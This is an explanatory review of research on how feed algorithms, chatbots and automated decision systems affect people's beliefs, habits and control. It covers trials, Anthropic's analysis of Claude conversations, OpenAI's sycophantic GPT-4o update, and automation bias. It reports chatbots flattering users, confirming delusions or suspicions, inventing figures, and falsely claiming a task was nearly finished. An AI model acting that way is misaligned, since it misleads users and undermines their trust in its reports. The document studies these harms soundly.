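Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, kept people on X's algorithmic feed but changed how much they saw of one type of post. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension moved the posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

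After a week, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are small on that scale, though Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The true figure for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. The researchers measured these feelings the day after the trial ended, so they could not tell how long the change lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but reported no significant difference in their emotions afterwards.

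The trial by Gauthier and colleagues did not change feelings about the other party, while the much shorter trial by Piccardi and colleagues did. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues directly changed the amount of hostile material in the feed, whereas Gauthier and colleagues changed the type of feed. Switching feeds removes some hostile posts but may add others, because a chronological feed can be full of them if the user follows hostile accounts.

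The same reasoning may explain part of the null result from 2020. The switch to a chronological feed changed many things at once, and some of the effects could have cancelled out. It also came after people had spent years choosing whom to follow. Facebook and X may also have different effects, and companies can change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers. The 2020 trials are still good evidence that about three months without ranking does not undo any effect a feed has had on its users' politics, but they are much weaker evidence that ranking never had an effect.

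A shift in opinion alone does not establish a loss of control. People can change their minds about Zelensky because they have read a good argument, and neither trial on X tested whether participants' beliefs became less accurate or whether they would have objected to the change. But 74% of participants in Piccardi and colleagues' trial did not notice that the extension had affected their experience of X. Switching to a chronological feed may not fully remove the algorithm's influence either, because the feed shows posts from accounts that the algorithm may have led users to follow.

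### Use that people would rather avoid

Someone can spend an hour on a feed after meaning to spend ten minutes, even if none of their opinions change. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much social media use is unintended in this way. Their 2020 experiment tested two interventions on roughly 2,000 American adults, according to a later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues.

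One intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less. They continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. The other intervention let people set limits on their own future screen time, and people given this option used social media substantially less. A person who always sticks to their plans would gain nothing from such a limit, so if people choose limits and then use their phones less, they must have expected to use them more than they wanted to.

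The drop in use under the limits probably understates the problem, because people who do not realise they will overrun have no reason to set a strict limit. Allcott and colleagues found that participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits build up. Habit also multiplies the effect of temptation. As an invented example, suppose temptation adds 10 minutes to someone's use each day, and half of any extra use carries over to the next day as a stronger habit. The excess then grows from 10 minutes a day towards 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes.

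Allcott and colleagues built an economic model of habit and temptation and fitted it to the results of the experiment. They calculated that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

This is a large effect, though people still want more than two-thirds of their use by their own standards. Unlike a simple difference between two groups, the estimate depends on the model. It also gives more weight to what people plan to do with an evening than to what they do once they start scrolling. That is a judgement about which preferences count, though most people who complain about their phones would probably agree with it.

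The experiment did not test what causes the self-control problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The 31% figure does not show how much design is to blame, because people also watch more television and eat more biscuits than they intend to. To find out, researchers would have to vary a feature such as endless scrolling and see whether the figure changes.

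### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person with perfect self-control may still be unable to leave a platform without losing touch with everyone on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this problem with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Economists usually measure what a product is worth to people by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, both platforms made the students in the experiments better off. Brookings (2026) reports that almost all the users in the sample were willing to pay for access.

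The usual measure leaves out the harm a popular product does to people who don't use it, such as a student who misses parties because the invitations are on Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore also measured what students would pay, or need to be paid, for the platform to disappear for everyone. The students had real money at stake in their choices.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two answers can conflict. Suppose a world where nobody uses Instagram is worth $0 a month to a student. Using it along with everyone else is worth −$15, because it takes up her evenings and makes her feel worse. Being the only one not using it is worth −$50, because she is left out.

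- To leave alone, she would need to be paid −15 − (−50) = $35.
- For everyone to leave, she would pay 0 − (−15) = $15.

By the usual measure, the $35 shows that Instagram benefits her, even though she would be better off if it did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they included the effects on non-users, the estimated value of both platforms to the students fell from positive to negative. Many active users preferred a world without the platform they were using.

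The sample consisted of more than 1,000 American college students, who may feel more pressure to be on these platforms than their parents do. They also had to imagine life without a platform they had used for years, and some may have forgotten that another app would soon replace it. Still, this is the clearest evidence of people losing control while they remain able to quit and their wishes stay the same. Each student can delete the app, but they want everybody to delete it, and none of them can bring that about alone.

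Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that luxury brands can create the same trap if people without them lose status, so the trap does not depend on a clever algorithm. It is therefore evidence that people can lose control of a tool, but little evidence that mind-shaping tools differ in kind from tools that save effort.

### A month with a chatbot

People may also come to depend on chatbots for company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

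Fang and colleagues report that none of this made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, and loneliness may have led people to use it more. The trial also could not test whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

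In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 participants either to chat with a companion for 21 days or, as a control, to play word games. The companion had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported more effects on their dealings with other people, but this is a correlation within the chatbot group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial of the same size and design in which the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the trial ended. With fewer than 100 people in each group, these trials could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

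At least one trial has found a benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, on students at several institutions. Loneliness and the sense of belonging both changed slightly more favourably among students with the app. The standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04, and both were only narrowly statistically significant. A product built for students' well-being may also behave quite differently from one built to keep people talking.

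### Chatbots that act like friends

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. The researchers made five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal activity along a single dimension. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

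At first, people rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly models less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. Companies that train chatbots on ratings of single conversations would measure something like the initial gap and miss how much it shrinks with repeated use.

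By contrast, attachment was higher among people with the friendlier models. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

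They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of this pattern. That figure means little alone, because sorting people by whether two ratings rose or fell will put some in each group by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Having a friendlier model instead of a colder one led about one more person in every 23 to show the pattern (roughly 4 in 100). When people also talked about personal matters instead of politics, the increase was one in 11.

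The month with a friendlier model made no difference to people's emotional health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way, so Kirk and colleagues can rule out anything but a very small benefit or harm for the average person. The friendlier model also had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off and those who discussed politics were better off, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

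These results are mixed evidence of dependence. Feeling a little sad at the end of a conversation is much milder than being unable to stop, and the rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. But the trial lasted only a month, and the model was much less capable than leading ones. Attachment peaked with moderately friendly models and fell with the most effusive ones, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the peak.

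### Acting on personal advice

People who feel no attachment to a chatbot may still let it make decisions for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

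The 16-point gap is hard to interpret because the chatbot gave less advice in the conversations about hobbies, but the 75.6% is striking even without that comparison. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and people were about as likely to follow advice with large consequences as advice with small ones. However, people reported this themselves, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Advice to sleep more or talk to one's manager is also easy to agree with, and people who follow it may only be doing what they already half intended to do.

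The advice did not make people better off than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on the researchers' well-being scale. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Since every group talked to a chatbot, the trial does not show how people would have felt after talking to a friend or to nobody.

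The researchers' software screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before participants saw it. When the researchers reviewed the intercepted replies, they found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages, which gives some reassurance about the quality of the advice. So the result describes people who followed mostly sensible advice and gained nothing measurable from it. Researchers could not ethically test in this way whether people would follow bad advice just as readily.

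In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had no prior information about them. With every version, people felt closer to the chatbot and more inclined to take its advice over the five days.

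Personalisation made little difference. It did not significantly affect how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they thought they had revealed, whether they regretted it or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the chatbot in a test at the end. After the first conversation, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. In the British trial, by contrast, access to personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The trials measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked about the advice on the same day. The effects in both trials are small for a feature that critics and companies both regard as powerful.

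More worryingly, by the end of the five days participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people for advice had fallen since the start among those whose chatbot had no personal information or only remembered earlier conversations, but held steady among those whose chatbot had the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a form feels more like a machine and so competes less with friends, but this is a guess. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the fall could have come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships. People who say they feel less comfortable asking a friend may also still ask.

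### Beyond a month

None of these chatbot trials lasted longer than about a month, but Ruth's preferences took a year to change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the longest follow-up. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It reports that people who used the service for companionship went on to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people.

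Only 439 of the original users answered the second survey, and the researchers had to correct statistically for those who didn't. They also hadn't assigned anyone to use a companion. A person whose friendships are falling apart may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, without the chatbot use causing the other changes. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to keep a control group away from companion chatbots for a year. That would be hard, since Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep programmers from using AI for a single session.

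## Chat records and what users say about themselves

Companies that run chatbots already have records of users' conversations, which they can study without recruiting anyone for a trial. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions at odds with their own values.

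### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland, when endangered species live there. Or the person might know what the forest is but be swayed during the chat into judging that economic needs come first, although they care more about the forest. Or they might understand the facts and their own values but, short of time, ask the chatbot to write a public comment and send one that misstates their position.

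Values in this sense are lasting principles, and Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover their own. A chatbot that replaces a user's judgment with its own can therefore disempower the user even if its judgment is good. This view is closer to Christman's account of autonomy than to Veluwenkamp's account of control, in which good reasons count even if the person does not recognise them.

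Losing a skill need not disempower anyone under Sharma and colleagues' definition, which concerns what happens to a person in the situation they are in. The loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where the ship is and can steer it where they want, so the loss makes no difference while the GPS works. Chin and colleagues might still count it as a loss of control, because a sailor with no other way to navigate is in trouble when the GPS fails.

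### Potential harm and harm that happened

A transcript seldom shows what a user values or what they did after closing the app, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The visit has the potential to disempower the patient, but does so only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest.

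One Claude model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for harm. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to the chat to say they regretted following the advice.

| Form | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
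|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude endorses a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

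Severe potential to distort beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, though still above one in 10,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, an assumption Sharma and colleagues consider conservative, the first rate gives

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

At the same volume, the rates in the table would mean about 48,000 conversations a day with signs of distorted beliefs and 18,000 with signs of distorted actions. All these figures assume that other chatbots have the same rates as Claude, but Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ substantially.

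Rates this low are also sensitive to mistakes by the model that does the rating. The 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level is enough to count a moderate case as severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

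The count of actual harm may be too low for a different reason, since it includes only people who showed signs of it in the same conversation. Someone who sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it a month later would not be counted. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent Claude-drafted messages to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many regretted it at once. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most still believed the theories when the conversation ended.

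Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often it agreed with something the user already suspected, most commonly about what somebody else was thinking. In the most common pattern, the user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. This resembles the contrast between asking for help with a spreadsheet and asking whether to leave a partner. But some of the gap comes from how disempowerment is defined, since a programmer who lets Claude choose a sorting method is handing over a decision that involves little value judgment.

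Harm was also more likely when users were in distress, were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. These correlations do not prove that attachment or dependence makes people easier to mislead, because someone who already believes that the neighbours are spying on them may both depend on Claude and draw false conclusions from what it says.

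### What users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, while those with distorted value judgments or actions scored well below.

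This is probably because the signs of distorted judgments and actions often included regret, whereas people who have adopted a false belief think they have learned something. A company that trains on ratings would therefore get some warning about bad advice that users regret, but little about false beliefs they are glad to have. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The live chats in Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that people prefer flattery, because the participants who got the flattering chatbot were chosen at random.

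Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores as the reward instead of training directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would give higher scores to disempowering replies. They used AI to write 360 prompts likely to draw out such replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and had another Claude model judge which were disempowering. They then took several replies at a time, kept the one the preference model scored highest, and checked whether the share of disempowering replies rose or fell.

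Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the replies are disempowering and the preference model picks the best of four.

- A preference model that always avoided disempowering replies would pick one only if all four were disempowering, which happens 0.4⁴ ≈ 3% of the time.
- One that always favoured them would pick one whenever it could, which is 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the time.
- One that was indifferent would pick one 40% of the time, however many replies it had to choose from.

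Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, behaved much like the indifferent one. Training on it would probably not make this problem much worse, but would not fix it either. The prompts were unlike ordinary use, and the judging model sometimes rated seemingly equivalent replies differently, which could have hidden a small preference in either direction.

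In the same feedback data, the share of interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took place over several months, so the releases cannot fully explain it. People also asked more about personal matters, but the share rose within the riskiest subjects too, so the change in subjects cannot fully explain it either. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

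Or the people giving feedback may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 5%, are worrying. If a better model then eliminates 300 complaints about broken code, the same 50 make up 7% of the remaining 700, although nobody is worse off. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company's staff led the study of its product, and its own models did the rating. The other two authors came from the University of Toronto and the research group ACS. Outsiders cannot check the transcripts, which Anthropic keeps private to protect its users. The findings are unflattering enough to make a deliberate whitewash unlikely. It is harder to rule out that Claude models miss the same problems when rating replies as when writing them. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same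 analysis on their own chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

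OpenAI gave more detail a few days later. Its standard tests before the launch had generally looked good, but none of its required launch checks measured sycophancy. Two days after the release the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Restoring the earlier version then took about 24 hours. OpenAI also said it had realised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

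The ratings may not have been the main cause, but Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," Lowe wrote in a comment that appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. It is hard to tell from this case how a few days of flattery affected users, because OpenAI published no data on what they believed or did afterwards. The early testers' approval shows that the usual measures can miss the problem. Other users complained once the update was public, perhaps because the flattery was so obvious. A milder version might have drawn the same approval and fewer complaints.

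In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company let paying subscribers use the old model again. These users were not asking for the April version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. The protests show that users felt strongly, but they may have been objecting to the loss of a companion, a writing style they liked or a tool their work depended on. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which randomly assigned people to friendlier or colder chatbots, is better evidence of attachment.

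### Surveys of people who use AI

Surveys can cover what people do with an answer after they leave the chat. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three tasks they had done with it. People said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples, for instance by checking an answer against another source.

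Participants also rated how confident they were that the AI could do each task, on a five-point scale. With each extra point of confidence, the odds that they reported thinking critically roughly halved. For example, a 60% chance (odds of 1.5 to 1) would fall to about 43% (odds of 0.75 to 1). Participants reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task.

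People said that AI reduced the effort of most kinds of thinking. They reported that understanding and organising information took less effort in 79% of examples. Evaluating it took less effort in only 55%, and more in 16%. A lawyer complained that ChatGPT tended to invent information that supported whatever he was arguing, and that he had to check it by hand. But a salesperson with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results.

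Confidence in AI may be linked to less critical thinking because people are confident in AI on easy tasks, where it is usually right and careful checking would waste their time. Lee and colleagues do not claim that confidence causes people to think less. They noticed that some participants confused making less effort with thinking less critically, especially when happy with the answer. All but one of the authors worked for Microsoft, which sells AI tools for office work.

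*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) used surveys and interviews with 666 people and found that more frequent users of AI tools showed weaker critical thinking, particularly among the young (reported in Dolan, 2025, *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*). Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for much of this link.

The link between AI use and weaker reasoning could arise because people who use AI get used to leaving the work to it and then think less well. It could also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more to avoid it. A statistical analysis can find that offloading accounts for the link in both cases, and researchers cannot tell from a survey which came first. Age, education and occupation may also affect both how much people use AI and how well they reason.

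### Two sets of interviews

Farhat interviewed 45 daily ChatGPT users in France, aged 18 to 25, for *When AI Thinks for Us* (2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation* that many had begun to doubt their own judgment and sought ChatGPT's approval even for the wording of a simple email. One student had stopped taking notes and said, "I feel like my memory has become weaker." Another participant felt "completely paralyzed" when ChatGPT went down during a work project. But some used it mainly for tedious work or as a starting point for their own ideas, and said it made them more confident.

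People in a second set of interviews were much more positive about AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily. The researchers collected video diaries and then visited people at home or at work for interviews of about two hours. People most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. One woman in Singapore said it had sped up her career and raised her pay.

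Mistakes did little to put these people off. Rhonda, a business owner, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. A medical student whose chatbot had made up a figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

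People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and was estranged from friends and family. She said a chatbot had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People with stable lives tended to use AI for narrower purposes and to feel less changed by it. Angela's circumstances are also close to those in which Sharma and colleagues found more potential for harm. She may still have been right about the benefits, since advice, whether good or bad, has the most effect on someone with nobody else to ask.

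The two sets of interviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Farhat set out to document the downsides of heavy use, while Google paid for Beacock and colleagues' study and employed several of them, yet both studies recorded good and bad experiences. Travis, an American in the Google-funded study, was delighted with AI's help in analysing data but caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum. Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that some of the gains may be illusory, because people can feel more capable without having learned or achieved anything.

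### When people do not notice the influence

All these surveys and interviews are accurate only if people know how AI has affected them. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, most people who saw the suggestions denied that the assistant had influenced them. If that is common in ordinary life, self-reports will contain errors, and the errors may be largest for the people AI has changed most.

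An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a survey's result. Suppose AI has changed the opinions of 200 out of 1,000 light users, and 25% of those 200 have noticed. Among 1,000 heavy users, it has changed the opinions of 400, but they are so used to its advice that only 5% of them have noticed. In both groups, 10% of the people whose opinions AI has not changed wrongly think it has.

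| | Influenced by AI | Influenced, and say so | Not influenced, but say they are | Total who say AI influenced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 200 | 50 | 80 | 130 (13%) |
| Heavy users | 400 | 20 | 60 | 80 (8%) |

A survey would find that heavy users were less influenced, even though AI had changed twice as many of them. Surveying more people would not correct this error and would make the wrong answer look more certain.

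People can report reliably on some things, such as panic during an outage or regret about a message. They are less able to judge whether their memory has declined, because they would have to compare it with how it would have been without the chatbot. The French student, for example, may have had harder courses that year. A proper memory test would give a score in place of the student's impression, but it would not show what caused the result.

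Asking someone else can help. In each of the three countries, Beacock and colleagues invited a friend or relative of each of four participants to a joint interview, partly to find out where the two accounts differed. Ruth's sister would have noticed that they no longer cooked together on Sundays, but she might never have guessed that an assistant had anything to do with it.

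## Officials and companies that hand decisions to AI

Many organisations require a person to approve what an AI system recommends. A caseworker signs off on a fraud warning or a doctor confirms a reading, and either can refuse. The control this gives them depends on whether they would notice a mistake.

The main reason to doubt human oversight of AI is automation bias, the tendency of people who supervise a machine to accept its output even when other evidence contradicts it. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people do this because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own.

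### How often reviewers catch mistakes

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of AI suggestions. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without AI, and they might have found some of the 12 cases hard anyway.

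Bad advice may also mislead people whatever its source. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label.

Newer studies have found lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. This corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and made a correct judgment wrong in 38, about 7% of the total. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger. The 7% understates how easily wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

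*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that incorrect advice misled 9.0% of a sample of the American public and 3.9% of cadets at the West Point military academy. It did not test whether people miss problems that the system fails to mention.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked AI suggestions for an annotation task, and found that their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did.

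Office workers with a queue of cases also have to do extra work to disagree with the AI, but they may care more about the result than paid volunteers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The radiologists do not fit this pattern.

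Catching mistakes is also only half of a reviewer's job, because a reviewer can overturn correct decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes corrects 200. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 285 new mistakes, and the total rises from 500 to 585. In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

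c(1 − p) > wp

where p is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its mistakes that the reviewer catches and w is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. At 95% accuracy, c has to be more than 19 times w, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times w. So the better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. A reviewer who prevents one wrongful arrest may be worth several needless delays.

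### Green's case against relying on review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, since an agency can have someone approve every result without reading it. Letting officials overrule a system doesn't help when they use that power badly. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override algorithms, but mostly to detain defendants whom the algorithm would release. Policies that require meaningful human input generally expect reviewers to understand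 the system, yet explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces the tendency to defer to automated systems but doesn't eliminate it.

Green also argues that requiring human review can make a faulty system acceptable without correcting it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, and that if they do, the court can't reassure people that sentences would have been the same without them.

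Human review also gives officials and companies someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies had far more say than the detectives over whether the city used such a system.

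The evidence for the first argument is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. People also do better when they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. But the second argument does not depend on reviewers doing their job badly, since even a good reviewer can be blamed for a system that someone else chose.

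Green argues that an agency should have to show in public, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of review works. An agency that cannot show both should not use the algorithm. Green does not conclude that governments should leave the decisions to algorithms.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay childcare benefits in full, often leaving them with debts of tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, its benefits office used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials received no information about why the model gave an application a high score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the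 model's use of Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators was unlawful and discriminatory.

The model was only part of the problem. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency under suspicion. And the office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of the costs could lose a whole year's benefit. People made both of those choices, and people had several chances to undo them:

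- The officials who examined risky applications could have insisted on knowing the reasons for a score.
- In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice.
- In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the office had treated 232 families too harshly, and called for compensation. Most of them waited years for it.
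- The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.
- Ministers and members of parliament could have softened the law, which had no general exception for hardship.

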